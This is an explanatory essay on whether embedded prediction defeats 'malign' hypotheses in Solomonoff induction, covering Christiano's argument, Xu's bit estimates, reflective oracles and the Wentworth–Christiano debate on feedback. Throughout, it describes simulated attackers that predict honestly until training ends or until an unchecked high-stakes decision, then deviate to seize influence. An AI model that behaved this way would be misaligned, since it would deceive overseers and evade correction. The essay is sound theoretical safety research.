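# Whether embeddedness alone can defeat malign hypotheses in universal induction

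## How universal induction could come to trust a manipulative hypothesis

Universal induction is a general method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and most writers call it Solomonoff induction. The method starts with every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. As data come in, hypotheses that predicted them badly lose weight, and the method bases its predictions on the weights that remain. In theory, it learns any pattern that a computer could generate, and its errors add up to a finite total.

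In 2016 the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that universal induction is vulnerable to manipulation. Some short programs describe whole universes, some of those universes contain intelligent beings, and some of those beings might have reason to supply accurate predictions for a long time and then, at a moment of their choosing, a false one. Writers on the subject call such a hypothesis malign and the beings inside it attackers. Much of the debate has taken place on the forum LessWrong, where *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts on it from 2018 to 2025. A recurring diagnosis is that the problem arises because universal induction treats the predictor as a spectator outside the world who receives a stream of bits. A predictor that modelled itself as part of the world (an embedded predictor) might be safe. Participants disagree about whether that change is enough or the predictor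 also needs further constraints.

### The universal prior and its guarantee

Fix a programming language in which every program is a string of bits and no complete program is the beginning of another. The universal prior gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string x is then a sum:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

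If someone wrote the program by tossing a coin for each bit, M(x) would be the chance that its output began with x. To predict the bit after 0101, one compares M(01010) with M(01011) and rescales them to add up to one.

The real sum has infinitely many terms, but three hypotheses are enough to show the arithmetic. The lengths below are invented.

| Hypothesis | Length | Weight at the start | Probability it gives 0101 | Weight after 0101 |
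|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate 0 and 1 for ever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 1/32 |
| Toss a fair coin for each bit | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/128 |
| Print 0101, then only 1s | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 | 1/1024 |

At the start the coin has about 80 per cent of the weight because it is the shortest of the three hypotheses. Four observations reduce its unnormalized weight by a factor of 16. Alternation now has 32/41 of the total weight, the coin 8/41 and the third hypothesis 1/41. Alternation predicts a 0 and the coin gives it a probability of one half, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is (32 + 4)/41, or about 88 per cent. If the next bit is 0, the third hypothesis is permanently ruled out.

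That third hypothesis is a small example of the problem to come. It fits all the data as well as alternation does and departs from the pattern only afterwards. The prior gives it less weight than alternation only because writing the departure into the program takes five more bits.

The guarantee concerns logarithmic loss. When a predictor gives probability q to the bit that then occurs, it loses −log₂ q bits, which is zero if q is 1, one bit if q is 1/2, and ten bits if q is 1/1024. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states the theorem for any predictor that is a weighted mixture of hypotheses. On every sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most −log₂ w bits, where w is that hypothesis's starting weight. To prove this, note that the probability the mixture gives to a string is a sum of non-negative terms. One of those terms is w times the probability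 the hypothesis gives to the string, so the sum is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

With weights of 2^(−ℓ), −log₂ w is the length of the program. On the alternating sequence above, the predictor loses at most 5 bits in total, however long the sequence runs. If an n-bit program generates the data, the predictor loses at most n bits more in total than someone who knew the program from the start.

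All of this depends on the choice of programming language, but only within a limit. Adding a translator to the front of a program makes it run in another language, so the lengths of the shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most the translator's length. That constant can be large, so there are many universal priors, each favouring the hypotheses that its own language expresses briefly. No algorithm computes any of them exactly, and an exhaustive search through the hypotheses would take immense computing power, as Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Universal Predictors*. Whether the method is an ideal of inference is also disputed. Sterkenburg argues that no computable predictor can be reliable on all computable patterns, and that the advice to approximate this incomputable one gives almost no guidance on which approximation to choose.

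### A universe and a rule for reading it

A program can output a bit string such as 0101 directly, but a program that simulates a physical universe outputs the whole universe. The predictor sees only bits, such as those from a camera. Christiano's example is a camera that someone builds in 2020 and whose bits inform economically significant decisions. A hypothesis about that bit stream must give the laws and starting state of a universe, along with a bridge rule that specifies where in that universe to look and how to turn what is there into bits. Picking out the Earth among all the planets takes some description, and picking out one sensor on it, as it moves through space, takes much more. The intended hypothesis combines the predictor's actual universe with the bridge rule for its actual camera.

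Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), the standard exposition of Christiano's argument, shows how the two parts trade off against each other. Suppose the task is to predict what a certain person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room, another simulates the whole Earth and picks out the person, and a third simulates the universe from its beginning and picks out the person. The universal prior doesn't penalize running time, so the third program may well be the shortest, since the universe probably began in a simpler state than any room is in now. Its bridge rule offsets some of this advantage, because it has to locate one keyboard in the whole universe.

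Xu's fourth program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants run a simulation of ours, and outputs what the person types in their simulation. To show that such an indirect program can still be the shortest, Xu invents a variant of the programming language Python in which the programmer must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write a long program in this language is almost always to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and call the command that executes a quoted string as code. Nearly every short program would therefore bypass any safety feature that the new language had and ordinary Python lacked. Similarly, if the shortest program that outputs a person's typing simulates another universe, the prediction depends on whoever lives there.

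### Christiano's argument

The first premise is that simple universes can produce intelligent life. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few fixed rules, needs only a few bytes of code and supports very complex patterns. Christiano thought that even Turing machines (the textbook model of a computer) with two to four internal states could probably contain rich, habitable worlds, and Xu suggests 10 to 1000 bytes as a reasonable range for a universe with agents in it. These are guesses, since nobody has produced a civilization in so small a program. The argument for them is that evolution is a simple regularity that might start wherever there is enough room and time, and that agents with goals tend to extend their control once they exist.

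Inhabitants of such a universe could have a motive to manipulate predictions. They could study their universe's physics, find that the laws are very simple, and conclude that their world is among the more heavily weighted hypotheses for anyone who predicts with a universal prior. Their actions would then affect what that person expects to see. If that person also acts on the predictions, controlling them gives the inhabitants some control over another world. The argument can still work if most civilizations would find the project pointless. Each halving of probability is equivalent to one extra bit of program length, so a plan that a civilization would adopt only one time in a thousand penalizes its hypothesis by about 10 bits. Christiano considered this penalty significant but not a serious obstacle.

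The attackers then have to decide what to imitate. No single source can predict well in every world, so they focus on worlds where a prediction can gain them something. They study other universes, find the places where someone uses a universal prior to make an important decision, and work out which strings of observations go into it. The anthropic update conditions on the string going into an inductor, which excludes nearly every place in a universe from which one could read bits. The influence update narrows this further to inductors whose predictions affect important decisions. Attackers can also concentrate on predictors whose programming language happens to describe the attackers' own universe briefly. nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, doubts that this search makes literal sense, since nobody inside a computable universe can run an uncomputable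 prior or simulate someone else running it.

Christiano argued that this kind of imitation helps the attackers. Let q be the distribution of strings that are actually used in important decisions made with the universal prior, with each string weighted by how much the decision matters. Averaged over all those decisions, no predictor can achieve a lower logarithmic loss than q. Attackers who reproduce q will therefore, on average, gain weight relative to the other hypotheses as the data accumulate, although in any particular case they may guess wrong and lose weight.

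The attackers also need to write their string where a reading rule is likely to sample. They cannot see which rule, if any, someone has attached to their simulated universe, but they can reason about which rules are shortest. In the Game of Life, a short rule might sample one of the initially live cells once every fixed number of ticks. The attackers can take control of that cell and make it spell out the chosen string, and they can do the same at many other likely locations at once. They have time to compute the entire string before broadcasting it, because a rule that starts reading after an enormous but round number of ticks is hardly longer than one that starts at zero.

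To make this less mysterious, Xu reverses the situation and puts us inside the program. A program could simulate our universe and, every hour from the year 2100 on, output 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could control its output from inside the simulation by moving iron, even though the program is too long and arbitrary to carry much weight in anybody's predictions.

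A malign hypothesis consists of a simple universe and a short rule for reading data from it, which happens to read what the attackers are writing. Many other reading rules for the same universe miss the attackers' channel and produce rubbish, so the first observations eliminate them. The rule that reads the right channel keeps predicting the camera's data correctly. Christiano expected some civilizations to supply honest predictions indefinitely. He thought most would have some agenda and would sooner or later give up part of their weight in exchange for influence. Xu gives the example of a prediction that determines which program somebody will write and run next. By corrupting it, the attackers could get a program of their own running in the predictor's world.

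A simulated civilization can predict correctly and then switch without any extra code for the switch, unlike the third hypothesis in the table, whose author had to spell it out. The code of a malign hypothesis contains the laws of a universe, a starting state and a reading rule, but no instruction to deceive and no date. The inhabitants arrive at the plan to predict well and then deviate by reasoning about their position, much as the rules of the Game of Life produce moving patterns that no line of the code mentions. Xu concludes that the deviation adds nothing to the program's length. This seems right, but it answers only the objection that a program which switches must be longer than one which simply predicts correctly. It does not establish that the universe, the reading rule and the inhabitants' choice of target together take fewer bits than the intended hypothesis.

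The argument needs only one attackers' universe to be simpler than the rivals that predict equally well, even if that universe is not simple in absolute terms.

### Why the error bound allows it

A predictor that can make only finitely many mistakes can still come to trust a malign hypothesis, as a small calculation shows. Let the intended hypothesis be n bits long and the malign one m bits, counting the universe, the reading rule and the share of the attackers' effort that goes to this predictor. (An attack spread evenly over a million predictors adds about 20 bits.) Suppose that m is 10 less than n, that both hypotheses have predicted every observation so far, and that no other hypothesis has any weight left.

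The malign hypothesis then has 1024 times the weight of the intended one. At the critical moment, the attackers write a 1 where the camera will show a 0. The predictor gives the true outcome a probability of 1/1025 and loses 10 bits. This refutes the malign hypothesis, and the intended one dominates from then on. The predictor had already lost m bits, to within a small fraction of a bit, learning the record up to that moment. Its total loss is therefore n bits, the most the theorem permits.

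The bound limits the total loss but not when the losses occur, and a bit that decides who controls a great deal counts no more than a bit of background noise in a camera image. If a false prediction led someone to run the attackers' program, the predictor's later accuracy would not undo it. The attackers cannot keep doing this, since each exposed deviation destroys the weight of the hypothesis that made it, so they have good reason to wait for a single decision important enough to justify that loss.

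If the malign hypothesis instead takes 10 more bits to specify than the intended one, the same false prediction gets a probability of less than one in a thousand. The attack then fails unless the decision depends on very small probabilities. Whether the attack works therefore depends heavily on which of n and m is larger, and by how much. A good part of n is the bits that specify the bridge rule. The predictor needs those bits because its hypotheses are about its own stream of observations, and an embedded predictor might not need them in the same way.

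## What embeddedness means and which advantages it removes

An embedded predictor is part of the world it models. At least three changes to universal induction fit that description, and people debating malign hypotheses often conflate them. The first gives the predictor hypotheses that need no bridge rule. The second lets it model a world in which its own predictions have effects. The third makes it smaller than its world, so that it can't hold a complete hypothesis about anything that contains it. Only removing the bridge rule directly shortens the intended hypothesis, so the claim that embeddedness defeats the attackers may be plausible or unsupported depending on which change is meant.

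### The Cartesian predictor

The usual example of a predictor outside its world is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which combines universal induction with a rule for choosing the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards, and the two interact in no other way. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares AIXI to Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller. Alexei can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who is playing real life. She is made of the same material as her surroundings and is smaller than they are, and no fixed boundary marks which events are her inputs.

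Critics call AIXI Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. A hypothesis in universal induction is a program, and its only connection to the data is a fixed rule that the predictor observes whatever bits the program prints. The program may simulate a universe containing a computer in full detail, but nothing in the formalism identifies that computer as the predictor. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's anvil problem, AIXI can learn that anvils crush computers and still not expect an anvil to end its observations, because its hypotheses describe a stream that never ends. Adding programs that halt doesn't help much, because an instruction to halt takes extra bits and no past observation favours it.

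A defender of AIXI can answer that predicting an endless run of black frames with the lowest reward would work as well as predicting an ending, and that any learner, human or not, may fail to foresee its first anvil. This defends AIXI's predictions fairly well, but a Cartesian predictor still cannot use the fact that it is a predictor, which is the feature that matters for malign hypotheses. Its hypotheses must specify the whole connection between the world and the data.

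Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which Emmy differs from Alexei: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of parts. They warn that these differences are entangled. For example, a world much larger than the agent might contain copies of it, making it unclear which copy's inputs are the agent's own. This difficulty is treated below as a penalty in bits.

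### Hypotheses without bridge rules

A Cartesian hypothesis needs a bridge rule because the laws of physics give no observer a special place. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel add that if the predictor also acts, the rule must also translate its actions, such as a signal to a robot's motors, back into physics. They say this makes the hypothesis considerably longer, so a world with simple laws is "not simple at all" from the Cartesian point of view.

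They also consider the reply that, by the error bound, a bridge rule of a thousand bits can add at most a thousand bits to the predictor's loss, while a camera produces far more data than that in a second. Their first answer is that practical learning algorithms can slow down much faster than the length of the hypothesis grows. For example, an agent rewarded only for entering the right n-digit password needs time that grows exponentially with n. A more direct answer for malign hypotheses is that the attack depends on the difference in length between two hypotheses, and the worked example in the previous section needed a difference of only 10 bits. A thousand bits makes an enormous difference in prior weight, even though it is a trivial amount of camera data.

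Naturalized induction doesn't necessarily remove this penalty. In an older proposal that Demski and Garrabrant describe, the agent separates its introspective knowledge of itself, its hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. Such an agent can reason about damage to its own hardware, which AIXI cannot do properly. But the bridging hypothesis still needs a prior, and if that prior favours short rules, a long rule is penalised as much as before. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is the right structure, and say it is certainly not how we imagine babies learning.

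Infra-Bayesian physicalism drops the bridge rule. The predictor knows its own program. Each hypothesis jointly describes the physical world and what programs output, and an operation called the bridge transform uses this description to determine which computations that world runs. The predictor is located wherever the world runs its program, and its observations are the inputs on which the program runs there, so the hypothesis does not have to specify a camera as their source. Marcus Ogren's later version of the theory, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), also starts from the premise that the agent does not regard itself as inherently special.

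The claim that embeddedness shortens the intended hypothesis depends on this kind of embeddedness. The other two kinds could be fully present without changing the length of the bridge rule.

### Predictions that change the world

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who has to map the final route of a road that is still being built. The construction team will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so no map can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows. A predictor whose forecasts people read and act on can end up in the same position.

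Embeddedness poses a special difficulty for universal induction, which no program can compute. If someone did run a universal inductor, no program could exactly simulate the world containing it, so the true world would be missing from the inductor's hypotheses. A related difficulty in game theory is the grain of truth problem, which is to find a prior under which players who reason about each other all give some probability to how the others really behave. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, the two computations call each other forever.

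Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano found a general solution called reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can consult the same oracle. It answers at random when a definite answer would create a contradiction. An agent with access to one can treat other agents, including agents like itself, as ordinary parts of the environment.

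An agent with a reflective oracle still has unlimited computing power, so it is embedded in one respect but as unphysical as AIXI in another. It may also still receive a stream of bits and weigh programs for that stream by their length, in which case its intended hypothesis needs a bridge rule as before. Reflection lets the agent represent the fact that somebody will act on the prediction, which the attackers rely on. Whether it can use that fact to its own advantage depends on its prior and on how it makes decisions, neither of which is determined by having a reflective oracle.

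### A predictor smaller than its world

Emmy can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about a world that contains her, so the true world is not among her hypotheses. In technical terms, realizability fails. The error bound still holds, because it compares a mixture only with the hypotheses in it and doesn't require any of them to be true. But Demski and Garrabrant note that without realizability, the weights may oscillate forever, the probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of hidden variables may be wrong. The last of these is close to the problem of malign hypotheses, in which the predictor predicts the pixels correctly for years while being wrong about what produces them.

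Being smaller than its universe can also limit an agent in a milder way. The agent might know the universe's true laws and starting state but be able to work out their consequences only roughly. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty. Such an agent can't tell how well a short hypothesis fits the data, because it can't find out exactly what the hypothesis predicts.

This restriction affects both hypotheses. A small predictor can't simulate a universe full of attackers or its own universe, but it might still reason in outline about what attackers would do, as people do when discussing the subject. So the predictor's smallness doesn't obviously shorten one hypothesis or lengthen the other. It does raise the question of whether program length is the right penalty for a hypothesis, which is a separate objection to Christiano's argument from the one about bridge rules. Kosoy and Appel's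 theory connects the two objections. According to the discussion of their post, an agent that thinks of itself as part of the universe cannot have a full description of it, which is one reason the theory replaces single probability distributions with sets of them.

Demski and Garrabrant list "benign induction" under subsystem alignment, which covers conflicts between an agent and its own parts, so they don't treat malign hypotheses mainly as a defect of world-models. Their reason is that any search through a space rich enough to contain agents may turn up agents with goals of their own, which then have an incentive to look useful. An embedded predictor still has to search a rich space. They also insist that their headings are aspects of one problem, which leaves open whether better world-models would help, but nothing in their survey implies that embedding the predictor would be enough.

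### What the attackers know about the data

We can now define the anthropic and influence updates more exactly. Suppose we have a full description of our universe, from which a rule could read N streams of bits, such as the output of a camera, the contents of a hard disk, or the positions of certain grains of sand. If every stream gets the same weight, naming one takes log₂ N bits. If K of these streams are the inputs of inductors, anyone who knows that the data go into an inductor can ignore the rest and needs only log₂ K bits. The anthropic update saves the difference, log₂ N − log₂ K, which is the part of the location that a Cartesian predictor has to put into its bridge rule.

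Attackers divide their effort among the K remaining inductors according to how much each one's predictions matter. If a particular inductor receives a share s of that effort, picking it out takes −log₂ s bits. If every inductor mattered equally, s would be 1/K and the influence update would save nothing. If K were 2^150 and one inductor received a billionth of the effort, the number of bits needed to pick it out would fall from 150 to about 30. For an inductor that runs a thermostat, the share might be far below 1/K, and the update would make the malign hypothesis longer. The influence update therefore helps attackers only against predictors that matter more than most, though those are the ones people would most want to protect.

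The intended hypothesis of a Cartesian predictor gets neither saving automatically. Its program would have to include a definition of an inductor or of an important decision, which would add bits. The attackers work out both by reasoning inside a simulated universe, which adds nothing to the length of the program that simulates it. Sceptics of Christiano's argument dispute how long the direct definition would have to be.

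Cole Wyeth at first didn't think the universal prior needed repair. He reasoned that if it gives a lot of weight to being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then we should take that possibility seriously too, and it's hardly an attack. He describes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) how conversations with Sam Eisenstat and others changed his view. He came to think that universal induction has no built-in bias towards the possibility that a predictor is computing it, and he ties the anthropic update to that failure of embeddedness. This seems to me the right place to locate the asymmetry, whatever its size, because the attackers start from a true fact about the predictor's situation that the predictor itself cannot use.

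### A count of bits

The count below is a simplification for comparing the positions in the dispute. No participant uses it in this form, and its numbers are invented. It has six quantities, all in bits:

- P is the cost of our physics, including the starting state of our universe.
- B is the cost of the bridge rule, apart from the choice of a particular inductor.
- W is the cost of saying which inductor in the world is the predictor.
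- A is the cost of the attackers' physics, plus a penalty for the chance that nobody there attempts the attack.
- S is the cost of the rule for reading the attackers' output.
- W′ is the cost of finding our inductor on a list that ranks inductors by influence.

In the terms of the last few paragraphs, B is the saving from the anthropic update, W is log₂ K, W′ is −log₂ s, and W − W′ is the saving from the influence update. The intended hypothesis costs P + B + W. The malign hypothesis costs A + S + P + W′. It includes P because the attackers have to single out our universe from all the others they could study. The difference between the two costs is the malign hypothesis's lead:

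lead = (P + B + W) − (A + S + P + W′) = B + W − W′ − A − S.

Since P cancels, the complexity of our own physics doesn't affect the result. If B = 150, W = 150, W′ = 30, A = 150 and S = 20, the lead is 150 + 150 − 30 − 150 − 20 = 100 bits, so the malign hypothesis has 2^100 (about 10^30) times the weight of the intended one. The table gives this case and four variations, leaving P out of both totals.

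| Case | Intended hypothesis | Malign hypothesis | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian predictor, A = 150 | 300 | 200 | Malign, by 100 bits |
| No bridge rule, A = 150 | 150 | 200 | Intended, by 50 bits |
| No bridge rule, A = 60 | 150 | 110 | Malign, by 40 bits |
| No bridge rule, location free for both, A = 150 | 0 | 170 | Intended, by 170 bits |
| No bridge rule, location free for both, A = 60 | 0 | 80 | Intended, by 80 bits |

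Removing the bridge rule helps the intended hypothesis by 150 bits. If A is 150, this moves the intended hypothesis from far behind to far ahead, leaving the malign hypothesis with about one part in 10^15 of the weight. If A is 60, the malign hypothesis still leads by a factor of about a trillion. The attackers no longer benefit from B, but they still need 120 fewer bits to specify location, and specifying their universe and its reading rule takes only 80 bits in total.

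The last two rows also omit W and W′. There, a hypothesis gets full credit if its world runs the predictor's program on the observed inputs anywhere, and it need not specify where. The intended hypothesis's total is only P. The malign one contains the same P plus an attackers' universe, so its total is larger by A + S for any positive values of A and S.

S could arguably be grouped with B, since a rule for reading the attackers' output is a kind of bridge rule, and a theory that eliminated bridge rules would eliminate both. Dropping S from every row except the first would shift the results by 20 bits without reversing any of them. A more serious simplification is that the count includes only one malign hypothesis. The weights of different attackers add up when they want the same false prediction, so a thousand equally simple universes whose attackers share an aim would together gain about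 10 bits.

Nobody knows the real values of A and S, but there are some guesses. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu bases an estimate on the Game of Life. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written the game's rules in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language, and Xu counts the shortest as about 4 bytes of real information. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and 2 bytes for the reading rule, then rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of language, because using the longest version of the rules instead of the shortest adds 720 bits, more than any gap in the table, though switching languages would also change the length of the bridge rule.

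Xu also guesses at how far attackers can concentrate their effort. He thinks that between one universe in a million and one in a billion might use a programming language that suits a given group of attackers, which gives them an advantage of 20 to 30 bits. He calls this narrowing the "anthropic update". Perhaps one decision in a thousand is important, which adds another 10 bits. If we read both as parts of W − W′, they total 30 to 40 bits, against a penalty of 128 bits for A + S. On those figures, the attackers would need a bridge rule of more than about 90 to 100 bits to get ahead, and removing the bridge rule would defeat them. This weakly supports the view that embeddedness is enough, because Xu offers the one in a thousand as a conservative figure and his range for A + S runs from 80 to 8000 bits.

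Once the bridge rule is gone, the malign hypothesis leads only if A + S is less than W − W′. The dispute is therefore about whether W still counts and how large A is. Kosoy holds that in her theory no bits are needed to specify location, which would put the predictor in the last two rows of the table, where the size of A hardly matters. Christiano objects that attackers can still gain by concentrating on influential predictors, which would keep the predictor in the second or third row. In those rows, a 90-bit difference in A determines which hypothesis leads.

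## The view that a theory of embedded prediction will dissolve the problem

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, doubts that malign hypotheses need a separate remedy. In a review of Xu's post, he argued that attackers can gain lasting influence only where the world contains the predictor or reacts to it. People already knew that universal induction breaks down in such worlds, and they need a better theory of those worlds for other reasons. He expects the attackers to stop being a problem once that theory exists. His argument depends on the effects that predictions have on the world, not on the length of the bridge rule.

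### Why enough data should disarm the attackers

Xu had conceded that attackers would have to specialize, because no method of prediction beats the universal prior across all possible worlds. Wentworth replied that even specializing would not help them in the long run, because in any single computable world, universal induction eventually predicts as well as the best program for that world. Attackers have influence only when they deviate, and they lose their weight if they keep deviating.

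The argument is easy to check for hypotheses that predict each bit with certainty. A hypothesis that fits the data so far but will get some later observation wrong drops out at its first mistake. The starting weights of all hypotheses add up to at most one, so the combined weight of those whose first mistake is still to come must shrink towards zero. The intended hypothesis keeps its weight. Eventually nearly all the remaining weight belongs to it and to hypotheses that make the same predictions about every future observation.

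Wentworth concluded that anyone who gives the predictor enough data before using its output is safe from malign hypotheses. He also admitted that nobody can work out how much data is enough, because the constant in the guarantee is uncomputable. If attackers plan to deviate at the millionth observation, the first 999,999 provide no evidence against them. They need no extra code to wait, and they would look for the moment when people stop training the predictor and start relying on it. A trainer who chooses a fixed amount of data therefore can't rule out attackers who are waiting for exactly that point.

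### Worlds that react to the predictor

The guarantee covers only computable worlds, so it can fail where the world contains a universal inductor or reacts to an inductor's predictions. Wentworth gives several examples. AIXI's actions affect its later observations. In a story about a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, forecasts can make themselves come true. And an adversary could run a copy of the inductor, see which bit the original is about to favour, and produce the opposite bit. The original would then guess wrong every time, and Wentworth says that any random program would outperform it.

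The copying example is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose the inductor gives a 1 a probability of 0.9 and the adversary produces a 0. The inductor loses log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while a fair-coin hypothesis loses one bit every round. After a hundred such rounds the inductor would have lost 332 bits and the coin hypothesis 100. Universal induction can't keep losing at this rate, because its error bound holds relative to each of its hypotheses on every sequence, including sequences that no program could generate. If the coin hypothesis is 3 bits long, the inductor's total loss can never exceed that hypothesis's loss by more than 3 bits. The adversary always produces the bit the inductor considers less likely, which has a probability of at most one half, so the inductor loses at least one bit per round. Its losses beyond one bit per round therefore total at most 3 bits, and its probabilities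 must approach one half. The inductor no longer has a true hypothesis to converge to, but it still does about as well as any program among its hypotheses.

Self-fulfilling forecasts support Wentworth better. Suppose a published forecast of a bank run reliably causes one, and the bank would otherwise be fine. If a malign hypothesis has most of the weight and predicts a run, the run happens and the hypothesis loses no weight. A rival hypothesis that leaves out the forecast's effect predicts calm and loses weight, even though it was right about what would have happened without the forecast. The error bound covers only losses on the sequence that actually occurred, not on the sequences that other predictions would have brought about, so attackers who can make otherwise false predictions come true escape the usual penalty.

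Wentworth accepts that the attack might carry over to practice, since real worlds contain agents who respond to forecasts, but he disputes the diagnosis. If attackers could take over whatever the world was like, one could study them as a self-contained problem, without asking what the predictor is for or how its surroundings respond. He thinks the guarantee rules out such a takeover, because attackers can't win just by being among the hypotheses. They also need something in the environment, such as a feedback loop or other agents. On this basis he goes further and expects better theories of reflection (reasoning about a world that contains one's own reasoning) and of embedded world-models to remove the attackers along with the other failures. He mentions infra-Bayesianism, the framework behind Kosoy and Appel's theory, as a possible example but says he hasn't studied it enough to be confident.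 He also leaves open whether the guarantee extends to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that other researchers designed with self-reference in mind.

The diagnosis has some force, because attackers gain only from predictions that somebody acts on, and a world where somebody acts on the predictions reacts to them. Attacks are therefore worth making roughly where the guarantee for computable worlds no longer holds. But it doesn't follow that the loss of the guarantee makes the attacks possible.

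### Mistakes that nobody can check

Christiano replied that malign behaviour requires only that the predictor gets no feedback on some important decisions and that the attackers can recognize which ones. The attackers can then deviate on those decisions and predict honestly everywhere else.

Suppose a predictor answers a thousand questions a day, and the true answers to 990 of them later enter its data. The true answers to the other ten never do, perhaps because those questions are about what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted. A malign hypothesis agrees with the intended one on the 990 and gives the attackers' answers to the ten. Each observation multiplies both weights by the same factor, so more data of this kind never changes the ratio between them. If the malign hypothesis starts 10 bits ahead, it has 1024 times the weight of the intended one on the first day and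 still has it a century later. The predictor stays safe if the intended hypothesis starts with that lead instead.

The argument about shrinking weight fails here because this malign hypothesis never makes an observed mistake. The example doesn't require the world to contain the predictor or react to it. The example would work the same way if everyone ignored the ten answers, although attackers would then have no reason to attack.

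Christiano agreed that the attackers wouldn't matter if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe. He also gave an example in which universal induction doesn't occur. An ordinary creature in a computable universe tries to estimate features of the universal prior by mathematical reasoning. It might conclude that much of the prior's weight lies with simple universes full of attackers, work out what they want, and adjust its predictions accordingly. The creature seems open to the same manipulation even though everything in its universe is computable.

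### What feedback has to provide

Wentworth said the point about feedback got closer to the central issue than his own explanation. But he took feedback to be information about which decision is correct, and he didn't think catastrophes were very relevant. If people can identify the correct answer in every class of problems that attackers could recognize, they can train the predictor on examples from each class and eliminate the attackers before using any of its output. They can't build that training set if attackers can recognize a class of problems where nobody can tell which answer is right.

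This weakens Wentworth's original claim. He said that when he wrote the review, he thought dealing with the attackers would require progress on reflection, embeddedness and outer alignment, which is the problem of specifying what one wants a system to do. He concentrated on the first two because he lacked a good explanation of where the third came in, and the point about feedback gave him one. No one can correct a predictor's mistakes about hidden facts without some way of specifying and checking those facts. On his revised account, a theory of embedded prediction would have to be accompanied by a way to do this.

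Christiano answered that judging decisions correctly isn't enough, because one also has to find the inputs on which the attackers would deviate. Suppose they plan to deviate on the day a certain headline appears. Anybody could spot the wrong answer, but a trainer would have to think of the headline in advance to include it in the data. People can search for such inputs beforehand, as adversarial training aims to do, or wait for them to turn up in use and correct the predictor afterwards. Waiting works only if no single mistake is catastrophic. Christiano thought it more realistic to expect a first wave, in which many systems meet such inputs at about the same time, than a single first case.

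Both requirements seem necessary. Wentworth's training set removes an attacker only if it includes the occasion the attacker has chosen, and a timely correction is useless if nobody knows the right answer. Neither requirement has much to do with whether the predictor can represent itself, since even a predictor with a perfect model of its own place in the world would get no feedback on a question whose answer nobody can check.

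### How a reflective inductor predicts itself

Christiano also asked what would happen if someone replaced universal induction with an inductor built on a reflective oracle. It seemed to him that the problem would be identical. Wentworth's reply dealt with feedback and did not answer this question. The question is a fair test of Wentworth's view, because reflective oracles were designed for worlds that contain the predictor. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had suggested using them to model "a predictor which predicts an environment it is itself embedded in".

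*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains why an ordinary universal inductor can't include itself among the things it predicts. The inductor has to find out what each program will output next, but some programs run forever without producing anything more. To avoid waiting for them, it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a program will stop. A halting oracle handles only programs that don't use one themselves, which excludes the inductor.

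Each question to a reflective oracle asks whether a machine T, given an input x, outputs a 1 with probability greater than p. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, define the oracle by two conditions:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers no.

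In any other case the oracle may answer at random. This happens if the probability of a 1 is exactly p, or if T might run forever and the probability that it never halts leaves it undecided whether a 1 should count as more or less likely than p.

Now suppose T queries the oracle about whether T will output a 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of the answer. If T's probability of outputting a 1 were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes, and T would always output 0. If the probability were below one half, the oracle would have to answer no, and T would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory. The only consistent probability is one half, which the oracle produces by answering yes half the time.

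Such oracles exist, and Leike and colleagues describe an algorithm that approaches one in the limit. At stage k, it considers the first k questions, with answers rounded to multiples of 2^(−k). It runs the machines for k steps and checks whether a proposed set of answers meets the two conditions so far. Its answers converge, but no one can tell at any stage how close they are to the limit.

Fallenstein and colleagues build their inductor in two steps, the first of which makes sure that no hypothesis can loop. The inductor asks the oracle whether the hypothesis's probability of a 1 is above 1/2, then tries 3/4 if the answer is yes or 1/4 if it is no, and keeps narrowing the range. It returns the first answer with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. If the hypothesis's probability of a 1 is 1/3, the answers run no, yes, no, yes, and the chance of returning a yes is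 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3. The procedure therefore reproduces the right probability and stops with probability 1.

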